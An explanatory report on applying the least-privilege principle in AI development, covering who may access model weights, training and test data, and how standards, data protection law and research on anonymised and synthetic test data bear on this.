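# Least-privilege access in AI development: anonymised test data for developers, no model weights for general users

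## What is least privilege, and what does it protect in an AI system?

Least privilege is a computer security rule that each person or program gets only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. For example, a payroll clerk can open salary records but not the company's source code, and a backup program can copy files but not edit them. The military practice of "need to know" is similar.

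In AI development, least privilege mainly protects a model's weights and its training data. The weights are the learned numbers that, together with the code to run them, make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere. The training data, from which the weights were learned, may include medical notes, bank transactions or private messages. Two restrictions have become common. Developers, meaning the people who build, train or test a system, test it on anonymised data. General users, who have no role in building or running the system, cannot obtain its weights or training data.

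### Origin of the rule

The rule took its familiar form at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, among the designers of Multics, an early system that let many people share one computer and keep their files on it. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) listed least privilege fourth among the project's five design principles. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) expanded the list to eight and said that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The 1974 version had covered only programs and privileged users. The wider wording matters here because neither a junior tester nor a customer is a privileged user in the old sense.

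Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the rule was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of privileged programs that can interact in unplanned ways, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Later writers usually add protection against deliberate attack, as the programming guide *Secure Programming for Linux and Unix HOWTO* does. They do so reasonably, because an intruder who takes over an account can at first do only what its owner could. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought the biggest complication in protecting a shared computer was that the intruder may be one of its legitimate users.

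They illustrated the general problem with an airline. A reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent can also print the passenger list for the flights that agent handles. The airline might withhold the list from the reservation agent so that a manager at the right level decides what to do when the police ask for it. Withholding it doesn't imply distrust, because the reservation agent has no use for the list.

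Least privilege works together with another of the eight principles, that nobody should have access by default until someone grants it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, the person who needs it will soon complain. If the system is open by default and an administrator forgets to block someone, the mistake has no visible effect and can go unnoticed for years.

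Saltzer recognised early on that least privilege has a drawback. When a single administrator has to approve every permission, they become a bottleneck, and people get into the habit of bypassing the controls altogether.

### Identity, permission and role

A person goes through two steps before opening a protected file. Authentication checks that they are who they claim to be, for instance with a password and a code from a phone. Authorisation gives them access to particular things. Someone with a stolen password can defeat authentication, but giving a person too much access is a failure of authorisation, and a stronger password won't fix it. Programs such as training pipelines and AI agents go through the same steps using their own accounts, called service identities, and they can have too much access too.

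Multics gave each file a list of who could use it and how. An entry could name one person or everyone on a project. Role-based access control extends this use of groups. An organisation grants permissions to roles, such as tester, and then assigns people to those roles. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written for the UK government, describes a company that builds a fraud detector. Its data scientists can access the training data, while its machine-learning engineers have permission to tune the model. When someone moves between the teams, an administrator changes that person's role and does not have to edit the permissions on each file. The method's weakness is that roles tend to accumulate permissions. If fifty people share a role and each needs access to one thing the others do not, the role may end up giving all fifty people access to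 all fifty things.

Permission also comes in kinds. Multics kept separate switches for reading a file, writing to it and executing it as a program, and the same division fits model weights:

- Permission to read the weights is permission to copy them, whatever the company intended.
- Permission to change them allows a person or program to retrain the model or overwrite it.
- Permission to run the model allows someone to send it inputs and receive outputs.

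A general user needs only the third kind. Giving it without the first is hard, because a person who runs a program on their own machine can normally read it as well. Saltzer considered an execute-only setting for Multics, which would have let people use a proprietary program without seeing inside it. He found it appealing, but it left technical problems unsolved and the project did not pursue it. Multics instead used a form of what Saltzer and Schroeder call a protected subsystem, which is a bundle of programs and data. Only the bundle's own programs can access the data, and everyone else has to call those programs at fixed entry points.

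Interface access to an AI model follows the same pattern. The weights stay on the company's servers, and the user reaches them only through an app or an API (a channel for requests from other software). This protection is imperfect. Saltzer and Schroeder had already noticed that if a database releases averages but no individual entries, a persistent user might still work out hidden facts by statistical tests. People who query AI models can try something similar.

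### What there is to protect

Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and denial of use to authorised users. The first two most directly concern who may read or change what. The table shows how they apply to five kinds of asset in an AI system.

| Asset | Loss of secrecy | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, and the checkpoints (saved copies) from earlier stages of training | Outsiders can run and alter the model beyond the company's control | The model behaves differently for every user; a bad checkpoint passes its fault on to later versions |
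| Training data | Personal records and confidential material get out | The model learns errors, or a hidden behaviour that an attacker planted |
| Test data, used to check that the model or the software around it works | Real people's records get out; someone can train a model on the answers and inflate its score | A faulty model passes, or a sound one fails |
| User logs, the records of what people asked and what the system did | Users' questions, documents and secrets get out | Investigators lose the trail, and a thief can hide a theft |
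| System prompts, the standing instructions that guide a model's behaviour | Competitors see business rules; attackers see which restrictions to work around | Behaviour changes across a whole product although nobody has touched the weights |

Some of the losses in the middle column are much easier for a company to undo than others. It can rewrite a leaked system prompt in an afternoon, but it cannot recall copied weights or give a patient a new medical history. This is a reason to set the tightest limits on read access where the loss is permanent, even if the file looks dull and few people ask for it.

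People may not notice tampering. A company can easily check a finished file by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and comparing it later. But a hash cannot help if the data was bad before the hash was computed. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body, states that poisoned public data will probably be discovered after training, if at all. Sotiropoulos recommends keeping backups of the last clean dataset and model version so the company can restore them. For critical systems subject to compliance rules, he also recommends keeping logs on write-once, read-many storage, so that even an administrator with broad powers cannot quietly edit the record.

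Disclosure and tampering are separate risks, so permission to read an asset need not include permission to change it. In Sotiropoulos's chatbot example, data scientists have access to the system prompt, but updates go only through an automated release pipeline. The developers of an open-weight model let anyone download its weights, but they still have good reason to care whether the copy on a download site is the one they published.

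### Who is involved

This report refers to four parties. The *developer* is the person who builds, trains or tests the system. The *data custodian* is the person or body that decides who may use a dataset and for what purpose. The *operator* is the organisation that deploys a model in its own products or infrastructure, such as a hospital that runs an appointments chatbot. The *general user* is anyone who uses the system but has no role in building or running it.

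One party can fill several of these positions. A company that trains a model and installs it in its own offices is both the model's maker and its operator. A model can also have several data custodians, because some of its data may come from the organisation that deploys it and some from public databases.

In this report, a developer is always a person, and the organisation that trains a model and holds its weights is the *AI company*. The official documents use "developer" more broadly. ETSI and the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), the voluntary code that Sotiropoulos's guide accompanies, use it for any business, organisation or individual responsible for creating or adapting an AI model or system. So when ETSI assigns developers a duty to protect confidential weights, the duty falls on the company, not only on individual engineers. ETSI also allows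 training data into a developer's training environment, but that does not mean every engineer at the company may open it.

ETSI's term "end-user" is close to "general user" as used here, and it includes employees. A lawyer or sales manager at an AI company who asks the company's own chatbot to summarise a contract is a general user of it, and working for the company is not in itself a reason to give them the model's weights.

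### The two restrictions

The first restriction is that developers test on anonymised data, from which nobody can identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used. Data with names replaced by codes is only pseudonymised if someone can still link the codes to people. The usual alternative is synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that resemble real ones. Sotiropoulos suggests anonymised transactions or synthetic datasets for developers of the fraud detector, and synthetic reference documents for developers of the chatbot.

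Access depends on the task, so developers can still use real records when their work requires them. The same guide, for example, gives data scientists access to training data. Someone checking that a screen displays a suspicious payment correctly needs only a plausible invented payment, while someone training the detector may need patterns that exist only in real payments. Least privilege gives these two people different access even if they have the same job title.

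The second restriction applies to general users, who can use the model only through an interface. The company anonymises test data before giving it to developers, but it does not give users the weights in any form. For most purposes users lose nothing, since someone who wants a letter translated does not need the weights. Some people do need them, including outside researchers, and whether they should have access is disputed.

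### Why the number of accounts matters

A simple sum shows what a company gains by keeping the list of permitted accounts short. Suppose that each account able to copy the weights has a 1% chance of falling to an attacker in a given year, and that the accounts fall or survive independently of one another. One account survives the year with probability 0.99, and all *n* of them survive with probability 0.99^n. The chance that at least one falls is therefore

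1 − 0.99^n

The chance of losing at least one account in a given year is about 10% with 10 accounts and about 87% with 200. It passes 50% at 69 accounts. The 1% annual risk per account is an invented figure, chosen to make the arithmetic easy, but the chance of a loss rises with the number of accounts whatever figure is used.

The same calculation also shows the value of separation of privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, under which an action needs two keys held by different people. If copying the weights requires any two of ten accounts, the attacker's chance of getting enough of them drops from about 10% to about 0.4%. With 200 accounts, the chance of getting two is still about 60%, so the number of accounts with access must be kept small even under a two-key rule.

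The weak assumption here is that accounts are compromised independently. Accounts at one company share a login service, a brand of laptop and exposure to the same phishing emails, so they tend to be compromised together. In the extreme case, either all ten are compromised at once or none are. The chance of losing at least one is then 1%, well below the 10% that the formula gives. But an attacker who gets in holds every account, so the two-key rule no longer helps, and its failure rate rises from 0.4% to 1%. For a given risk per account, shared weaknesses make break-ins rarer but much more damaging.

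Attackers also choose their targets. If a company cuts the list from 200 accounts to 10, a determined thief will concentrate on those ten, and the risk to each will rise above 1%. However, it would have to reach about 18% per account before the company's overall risk was as high as before. Sharing one login among many people can undo the gain more easily. It lowers *n* on paper, but the password spreads and nobody can tell afterwards who did what.

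Counting *n* accurately is harder than reading a list of names. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the problem by asking whether there is any way that a user called O'Hara could get at file X. To answer, one has to check whether O'Hara has permission now, whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, whether O'Hara can change who is allowed to change them, and so on up the chain. The count should therefore include even an administrator who has never opened the weights but could quickly grant access to them, as well as the service identity of every pipeline that reads them.

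## What do standards and laws require?

No major standard or law fully requires both restrictions. European data protection law comes closest to requiring anonymised test data, because it forbids organisations to use more personal data than their purpose needs. EU and Californian law requires the largest AI companies to protect unreleased model weights but allows them to release those weights. The more detailed instructions are mostly in voluntary documents.

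### The UK Code and the European standard

In a technical standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The UK government uses the words the same way in its Code of Practice, which is voluntary. A company can ignore the Code without breaking any law, but it must meet every "shall" to claim that it follows the Code.

The UK government wrote the Code as the basis for an international standard, and ETSI kept most of the wording. ETSI published the text as a technical specification in April 2025, then adopted it as a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. A company has to follow a European Standard only where a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

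Four of ETSI's provisions bear most directly on who may read data and weights. All four use "shall", and "Developer" in them usually means a company:

- Provision 5.2.1-4: everyone who builds, runs or uses the system, and every data custodian, shall keep unauthorised people away from sensitive data, including training and test data.
- Provision 5.2.1-4.2: Developers shall give "proportionate protections" to any weights and training data that could be confidential.
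- Provision 5.2.2-1: Developers and operators shall evaluate their access controls and choose measures to secure APIs, models, data and pipelines.
- Provision 5.2.2-3: Developers shall create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that ensure separation and least privilege.

Only provision 5.2.2-3 mentions least privilege by name. Provision 5.2.1-4 forbids unauthorised access but leaves the organisation to decide whom to authorise. A company that authorised all its engineers to read customer records would arguably comply with 5.2.1-4, though hardly with 5.2.2-3. ETSI refers the reader to clause 5.2.3 for details on securing data, but that clause covers the software supply chain and has no rule on who may read a dataset.

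ETSI's provision on confidential weights does not apply to a company that publishes its weights, and ETSI does not require companies to keep them secret. Whether the provision applies can also change during a project. In the fraud-detection example that Sotiropoulos uses in the guide to the Code, a mid-size software company trains an openly available model further on additional datasets. Anyone can get the original weights, but the retrained weights may be confidential, so the company has to reconsider what protection they need.

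ETSI has no provision barring general users from having the weights. It requires companies that offer an API to outsiders to defend the model against attacks through that API, for instance by limiting how fast a user can send requests. It only recommends checking whether the model's outputs would let users reverse engineer its non-public parts or its training data.

None of these provisions mentions anonymisation. The advice to anonymise data appears in Sotiropoulos's guide, which gives examples of how to comply and states that other solutions may work as well.

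### Real data in development

Under Provision 5.2.2-3, training data that does not come from public sources "shall only be present in the training and development environments". A bank may therefore keep the transaction records it trains on in a development environment, but not in production, where the finished system serves its users.

On the same provision, Sotiropoulos advises companies to restrict sensitive training data to the development environment and isolate it from production. But for the fraud detector, the guide recommends using anonymised or synthetic transactions in development to protect customers' information. Taken literally, the two recommendations conflict over whether real customer records should be used in development.

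The difficulty arises because machine learning reverses the usual pattern in software. The programmers of a payroll system write its rules themselves and can test them on invented employees, so the system handles real salaries only once it is in production. Security rules for ordinary software are therefore meant to keep real data from getting back to the programmers. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Limitation of Production Data Use*, one such control for cloud providers and their customers, requires an organisation to get authorisation from the data's owners before copying production data into a non-production environment.

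A fraud detector learns from past transactions, so its developers need real records, or a very good substitute, before they have a product to run. After training, the system needs its weights and the new transaction it has to assess, but not the millions of old ones. The most sensitive collection of data is therefore used in development and is not needed in production.

The reversal is incomplete because production still receives live personal data as input, some of which the company may later collect to retrain the model. A chatbot that looks up answers in a company's documents follows the payroll pattern. It needs those documents in production, but its programmers can work with made-up ones, so Sotiropoulos recommends synthetic documents for development and testing.

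For the fraud detector, a company can follow both pieces of advice by separating training from the rest of development. The real records stay in a training environment that few people can enter, while the programmers who build the screens, the API and the surrounding software work elsewhere on anonymised or synthetic transactions. Sotiropoulos's advice on data access supports this reading, because it limits the fraud detector's training environments to essential team members and approved pipeline roles. But the guide never states the division outright. Someone who read only the advice on environments could conclude that data scientists should never train on real transactions, or that anyone who can enter the development environment may see them.

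### The US catalogue of controls

In the United States, the usual reference is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies must use it to select controls for their systems. For most private companies, it is voluntary unless a contract requires it.

Under NIST's least-privilege control, AC-6, an organisation should allow users, and programs acting for them, only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". NIST applies this to developing systems as well as operating them. Under optional additions to the control, the organisation reviews people's privileges at regular intervals, logs the use of privileged functions, and refuses privileged access to outsiders, though contractors and guest researchers can count as insiders. Privileged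 access means powers such as creating accounts or changing security settings. NIST's catalogue has no control written specifically for model weights.

Several other controls deal with personal data in testing. myctrl.tools' *SI-12(2) Minimize Personally Identifiable Information In Testing, Training, And Research* requires an organisation to choose techniques that minimise the use of personal data for those purposes. Its guidance suggests de-identification (removing what identifies people) and synthetic data. Under a related control in SPARTA's *Development Process, Standards, and Tools*, part of a security reference for spacecraft, the organisation must require whoever develops a system for it to minimise personal data in development and test environments.

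The control in myctrl.tools' *PM-25 Minimization Of Personally Identifiable Information Used In Testing, Training, And Research* minimises the use of personal data but does not eliminate it. An organisation authorises that use when the work requires it.

SA-3(2) covers "live data", meaning data from actual operations, whether or not it is personal. An organisation must approve, document and control any use of live data in development, test or integration environments, and protect those environments to the same level as the live data in them. If a hospital copies patient records into a test system, that system needs the same safeguards as the records system. The rule also resolves much of the difficulty with training data, because the level of protection depends on the data, even in a development environment. It therefore works equally well for a payroll system and a fraud detector.

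Even for a federal agency, only one of these controls applies by default. NIST includes SI-12(2) in its baseline for systems that process personal data, so an agency needs a reason to drop it. SA-3(2) is in none of the baselines, so an agency has to decide to add it.

### NIST's unfinished guidance for AI

NIST is also preparing overlays, which adapt the general catalogue to particular kinds of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes five: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The developer overlay would probably matter most for the two restrictions. It would match the catalogue's controls to the parts of a model that NIST's earlier guidance for developers identified as critical to security.

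The predictive overlay is the most developed. NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of it for a workshop on 14 January. Under the outline's version of AC-6, an organisation authorises "the minimum set of access rights for users, services, models, and pipelines". The rule covers people, services and AI agents, as well as data throughout the model's life. NIST suggests organisations consider giving every training pipeline, every service that runs the model and every monitoring agent its own identity. Each service account would have access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

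This clarification is useful because the 2020 text refers only to users and processes. But NIST put the new wording in the discussion that accompanies the control and left the requirement unchanged. NIST also states that organisations do not have to use the overlays.

The outline's list of further controls to include has SI-12(2) but not SA-3(2), although NIST warns that the list is incomplete. If SA-3(2) stays off, the overlay will lack the control that ties the protection of a development environment to the data inside it. The outline has a similar weakness on data theft. NIST assigns the control against data theft to deployment and maintenance, assuming that the impact may be lower during development and training. That assumption is doubtful for a model trained on confidential records, because ETSI's rule allows those records only in training and development.

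NIST planned to publish a draft for public comment by the third quarter of the US fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 June. No public draft had appeared by 20 October 2026, when NIST last updated *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, and the January outline was still the newest text. NIST changed the project's title that day from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, after an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The same five overlays are still planned, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow.

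### ISO/IEC 27001

Many companies organise their security around ISO/IEC 27001:2022, an international standard against which independent auditors can certify them. Control 8.31 requires an organisation to separate and secure its development, test and production environments, and control 8.33 requires it to select, protect and manage test information appropriately.

Both controls use "shall", but an organisation may leave out a control if it can justify the omission in writing. Neither requires anonymised data. The companion guidance, ISO/IEC 27002, is more specific and says organisations should not copy sensitive information into development and test environments unless those environments have equivalent safeguards. This is close to NIST's rule on live data, but it is only a recommendation. The 2022 edition is in force for certification, since certificates under the 2013 edition lapsed at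 the end of October 2025.

### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Unlike the standards, the GDPR is legally binding on almost any organisation that handles personal data within its scope.

Article 25 of the GDPR requires an organisation to build data protection into its systems from the design stage. By default, the organisation may process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose, which limits how much data it collects, how long it keeps the data and how accessible the data is. The limit on accessibility is close to a legal requirement for least privilege. If a hundred testers can open patient records and only three need to, the organisation has a problem under Article 25 even if nobody misuses the records.

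Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk and gives pseudonymisation and encryption as examples of suitable measures. The organisation must also ensure that staff with access to personal data process it only on instructions. Breaching either article can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The obligation for developers to test on anonymised data comes from the word "necessary"; neither article states it explicitly. An organisation could hardly justify using real patients' dates of birth to check whether a form accepts 29 February, so the GDPR effectively bans real records for that task. It does not ban using real scans to measure how often a cancer detector misses tumours, if the measurement needs them.

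Replacing names with codes helps an organisation comply with both articles, but the result is still personal data, so the GDPR still applies. Anonymised data falls outside the regulation if it meets a demanding legal test, which gives companies a strong reason to anonymise where they can. The regulation protects people rather than trade secrets, so it covers model weights only if they count as personal data, for instance because someone could extract training records from them.

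### Laws on securing weights

The EU's AI Act deals with weights more directly. Article 55 requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce it from 2 August 2026.

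"Adequate" is vague, and the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, fills it in. A company that signs the code commits to:

- naming the kinds of attacker its security should withstand, including insiders;
- keeping a register of the devices and places that hold the weights;
- encrypting the weights;
- authorising only the people and software that need access, and auditing that access.

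A signatory may use other measures if they achieve the same aims. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show the Commission another adequate way of meeting Article 55.

The code's security commitment exempts a model less capable than one whose weights are already available for download. It also stops applying to a model once the company publishes or securely deletes the weights. A company therefore does not break the commitment by deliberately publishing its weights, though the AI Act's other duties on systemic risk may still affect that decision.

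California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

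SB 53 does not set a minimum level of security, so a company with weak practices could comply with this part of the law by describing them accurately and following them. The duty is useful because it requires disclosure and makes the company answerable for its own promises. It also refers to internal parties, so a framework that covers only outside hackers is incomplete.

Neither Article 55 nor SB 53 mentions anonymised test data or imposes these duties on smaller AI companies. A mid-size firm with a fraud detector would look to the GDPR for rules on handling customer records and to voluntary standards for guidance on protecting the model's weights.

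| Text | Legal force | Anonymised data for developers | Weights kept from general users |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Not required; the UK guide recommends anonymised or synthetic data in examples | Not required; confidential weights need proportionate protection |
| NIST catalogue | Applies to US federal agencies; otherwise voluntary | Not required; some controls require less personal data in testing | No specific control |
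| ISO/IEC 27001 | Voluntary, with certification | Not required; companion guidance advises against copying sensitive data into weaker environments | No specific control |
| GDPR | Law | Required in effect where the task does not need personal data | Only where the weights count as personal data |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law; its code of practice is voluntary | Not covered | Adequate security required for the most capable models; no ban on release |
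| California's SB 53 | Law | Not covered | Large companies must publish and follow practices for unreleased weights; no ban on release |

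## Why test on anonymised data, and when do developers need real records?

Companies keep real records out of test systems because those systems usually have weaker protection than production and most tests don't need a real person's details. Developers need real records, or something very close to them, to measure how well a model works, particularly on rare cases and small groups of people. A blanket ban would make those tests worse, and the EU's AI Act contains an exception for one of them.

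### Why real records are at more risk in a test system

Programmers need to change a test system quickly, so they tend to put off adding firewalls, alarms and password rules until launch. This does little harm while the records are invented. Once someone loads real records, the test system holds the same data as the production system with less protection.

In 2020, the Polish energy supplier Fortum had customer data exposed when its IT contractor, Pika, was trying to fix a slow digital archive. Pika created an extra database and filled it with Fortum's customer data, but did not configure the firewall properly. Outsiders copied names, addresses, identity document details and contract data, and the breach affected more than 95,000 people. Fortum learned of it from two internet users who had got into the database, not from Pika.

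According to GRC Report's *Poland's Supreme Administrative Court Revives GDPR Fines Against Fortum & Pika*, the Polish regulator faulted Pika for using real data in a test environment without pseudonymising it first, and fined it 250,000 złoty (about $67,000). The regulator fined Fortum about 5 million złoty ($1.35 million) for not checking Pika's security or supervising the work. A lower court threw out the decision, but Poland's highest administrative court sided with the regulator and sent the case back for reconsideration.

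In a more recent case, an intruder would have needed even less skill. *ETid 3108* in the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, an online database of fines, describes a Slovenian company whose test environment held real personal data behind a publicly available username and password. On 20 January 2026 the regulator fined the company €4,650 and the responsible employee €200. The entry does not give the number of people affected. If the company had used invented records, the open login would have exposed almost nothing. The company's fine was probably less than good synthetic data would have cost, so it gives other companies little reason to change.

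Weak security settings can also carry over from testing to production. In July 2025 the same regulator fined another organisation €5,020 after it switched an app from test to production without protecting its API. The breach affected about 100,000 users, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. Anonymised test data would probably not have helped, because the breach exposed the live service.

More people also tend to have access to test systems, including testers, support staff and outside contractors, whose accounts may stay open after their contracts end. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2023 case against Ring, Amazon's home camera company, involved similarly broad access, though to customers' live recordings rather than a test copy. The commission alleged that Ring had let every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine watch any customer's videos, whether or not their work required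 it. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million.

One Ring employee allegedly watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women, some of them colleagues. When another employee reported this, a supervisor at first replied that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. The reply suggests that when developers use real records for routine work, it is hard to tell who is looking out of curiosity and who is doing their job. If developers normally use invented records, someone who opens a real one stands out.

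Regulators can also penalise unnecessary access itself. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 3109* describes a €5,500 fine in Slovenia in February 2026 against a company and a responsible person within it. The fine was for giving employees customer data they did not need for their work, which was followed by a data breach.

Finally, testing creates more copies of the data. A developer may copy a database to a laptop, a backup program may copy it again, and the owner of the original may not know about either copy. Debug logs, which record a program's activity so that programmers can trace faults, can also capture whole records by accident. In 2018 Twitter found that a bug in its live service had written users' unmasked passwords to an internal log. The company found no sign of misuse but suggested that all its users, more than 330 million people, change their passwords.

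These cases show that the dangers are real but not how common they are, because regulators publish the failures they find and nobody counts the test systems that hold real records without incident.

### Testing the software and testing the model

Much of an AI product is ordinary software around the model, and developers can test that software with invented records because they already know the right result. Testing the model means measuring how often it is right about the world. Invented records can't show this because they contain only what the tester already believes, for example about which payments are fraud.

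| What the developer wants to know | Data that usually suffices |
|---|---|
| Does the screen display a very long surname correctly? | One invented record |
| Can the service handle 5,000 payments a second? | Invented records in bulk |
| Will the new database accept everything in the old one? | Invented records first, then a controlled run on the real ones, which may contain faults nobody remembers |
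| What share of frauds does the model miss? | Real past transactions, with names removed |
| Does the model make more mistakes for one ethnic group? | Real results linked to people's ethnicity |

The same division appears in research on synthetic data. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) sets software testing aside as a separate use and concentrates on uses where the results have to be valid.

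OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, says in *General controls* that AI teams often neglect automated software tests because they mistake a model's good performance for proof that everything works. This can lead to unnecessary access to real records, because a team that checks its whole product by running the model on them will use them to find faults that invented records would have revealed.

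### What anonymised test data can miss

Some faults are too rare to appear in a small or tidy dataset. Suppose that one record in 10,000 makes a system fail, perhaps because a bank once stored refunds as negative payments. The chance that a random sample of *n* real records includes at least one such record is

1 − 0.9999^n

The chance that a sample includes at least one of the odd refunds is about 10% for 1,000 records and 95% for 30,000. Even a large invented dataset will contain them only if its maker thought of them or the program that generated it learned to reproduce them.

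A person whose record resembles nobody else's is easy to identify, so common anonymisation methods blur or delete unusual records. In *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) allowed their software to delete up to 20% of records, because limits of 15% or less prevented them from reaching the strictest levels of anonymity they wanted to test.

Blurring can also destroy the pattern a model is meant to detect. Two payments on the same card, made four minutes apart in cities 500 kilometres apart, suggest that someone has stolen the card details. If the data custodian rounds times to the day and places to the country, the two payments look ordinary. A fraud detector that would catch the theft in real use then fails the test, and its developers may spend weeks looking for a fault in the detector when the blurred data caused the failure.

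Arcolezi and colleagues measured how anonymisation affects fairness using three public datasets, including Adult, a standard set of US census records used to train models to predict who has a high income. They anonymised the records so that each person matched at least *k* − 1 others, trained models on them and repeated each experiment 40 times. Accuracy fell, and most gaps between groups widened. The share of high earners whom the model correctly identified differed between men and women by 0.2 without anonymisation and by nearly 0.8 at *k* = 100.

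That setting is extreme. The researchers treated every attribute except the outcome as potentially identifying, and they recommend a milder level, such as *k* = 10. They also anonymised both the training and test data, so the result does not isolate the effect of anonymising the test data. A developer who trains on real records and tests on anonymised ones might see a smaller or different distortion.

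They also found that anonymisation improved some of the fairness scores that check whether a model treats similar people similarly. These scores rose because the anonymised records had become more alike, so the model gave more people the same answer. A tester who relied on them would conclude that the model had become fairer, even though the gap between men and women had grown.

In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) better isolated the effect of synthetic data on testing. They trained models on real chest scans to recognise COVID-19, then tested them on 16,761 real images and the same number of synthetic ones. Accuracy was 99.6% on the real images and 98.7% on the synthetic ones, so the measured error rate was about three times as high on the synthetic images (1.3%) as on the real ones (0.4%).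 The synthetic test overstated the models' errors in this case, but another generator might produce images that are too easy and hide errors the models would make on real ones.

The synthetic images did better than the real test set for small groups of patients. A real test set may include only a few young women or very old men, so chance has a large effect on the results for those groups. The researchers compared both kinds of test with a much larger real set of 71,037 images. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, a score from −1 to 1 that allows for one diagnosis being much more common than the other. The table shows how far, on average, each test's score was from the large set's.

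| Size of the patient group in the small real test set | Error of the small real test | Error of the synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,500 images | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| 1,500 images or more | 0.070 | 0.178 |

On these figures, a hospital should use real images where it has enough of them and consider synthetic ones where it does not. However, the researchers tested only one generator on one dataset, and the result may look better than it is for two reasons. The generator was trained on many of the same scans that later made up the large comparison set. It also depicted age poorly. A separate model recognised the intended age group in at most 37% of the synthetic images, against 20% by chance, so a synthetic patient "over 80" may not look over 80. The hospital would also still have to let somebody use real scans to train the generator, which took 62,829 of them in this study.

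Other work is more encouraging about synthetic data. In *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025), fairness measures on synthetic records differed from those on the originals by less than 0.1 on average. With that accuracy, developers could notice a gap of 0.4 between two groups but could not confirm a gap of 0.05. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) proposes using synthetic data to help evaluate a model when the real test set is small, which is more modest than replacing the real set and probably more realistic.

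### Sensitive attributes and the AI Act

Testing a model for unfair treatment may require information that the model never uses. The fraud detector in Sotiropoulos's guide uses only transactions and is designed to avoid inferred personal characteristics. It could still block legitimate payments from one ethnic group more often than from another, for instance because the groups tend to shop at different hours. To check for this, testers need to know the ethnicity of the people whose payments it blocked.

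The GDPR puts extra limits on "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a company can compare error rates for men and women under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally gave the providers of high-risk systems an exception. A provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and high-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. Providers could use special-category data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) in July 2026 and moved the exception to a new Article 4a. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up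 copy of the amended Act, sets out the conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people can open the data, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
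- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not do.

This law applies least privilege to a single task. The conditions are essentially those of the old Article 10(5), but many more organisations can now use the exception. Article 4a extends it to deployers (the Act's term for operators) of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Union explains in the regulation's introduction that deployers can cause bias too, and so can systems outside the high-risk class, such as some tools that assess applications for public permits. The article allows these newly included organisations to check for bias but does not require them to.

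In January 2026, the EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, recommended that processing under the proposed extension remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, as the National Law Review reported. The final text kept the words "strictly necessary". The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, still lists special-category data among the areas where the Omnibus weakens or complicates safeguards.

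The wider scope matters more because none of the six conditions requires a regulator's approval in advance. The company decides whether synthetic data would have been good enough, and the evidence on that is mixed. A hospital with very few scans from one ethnic group might get a better estimate from synthetic images, as Ibrahim and colleagues did for small age and sex groups, and would then struggle to show that it needed the real ones. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would keep out even an independent auditor, who may be better placed than the company to find bias in its product.

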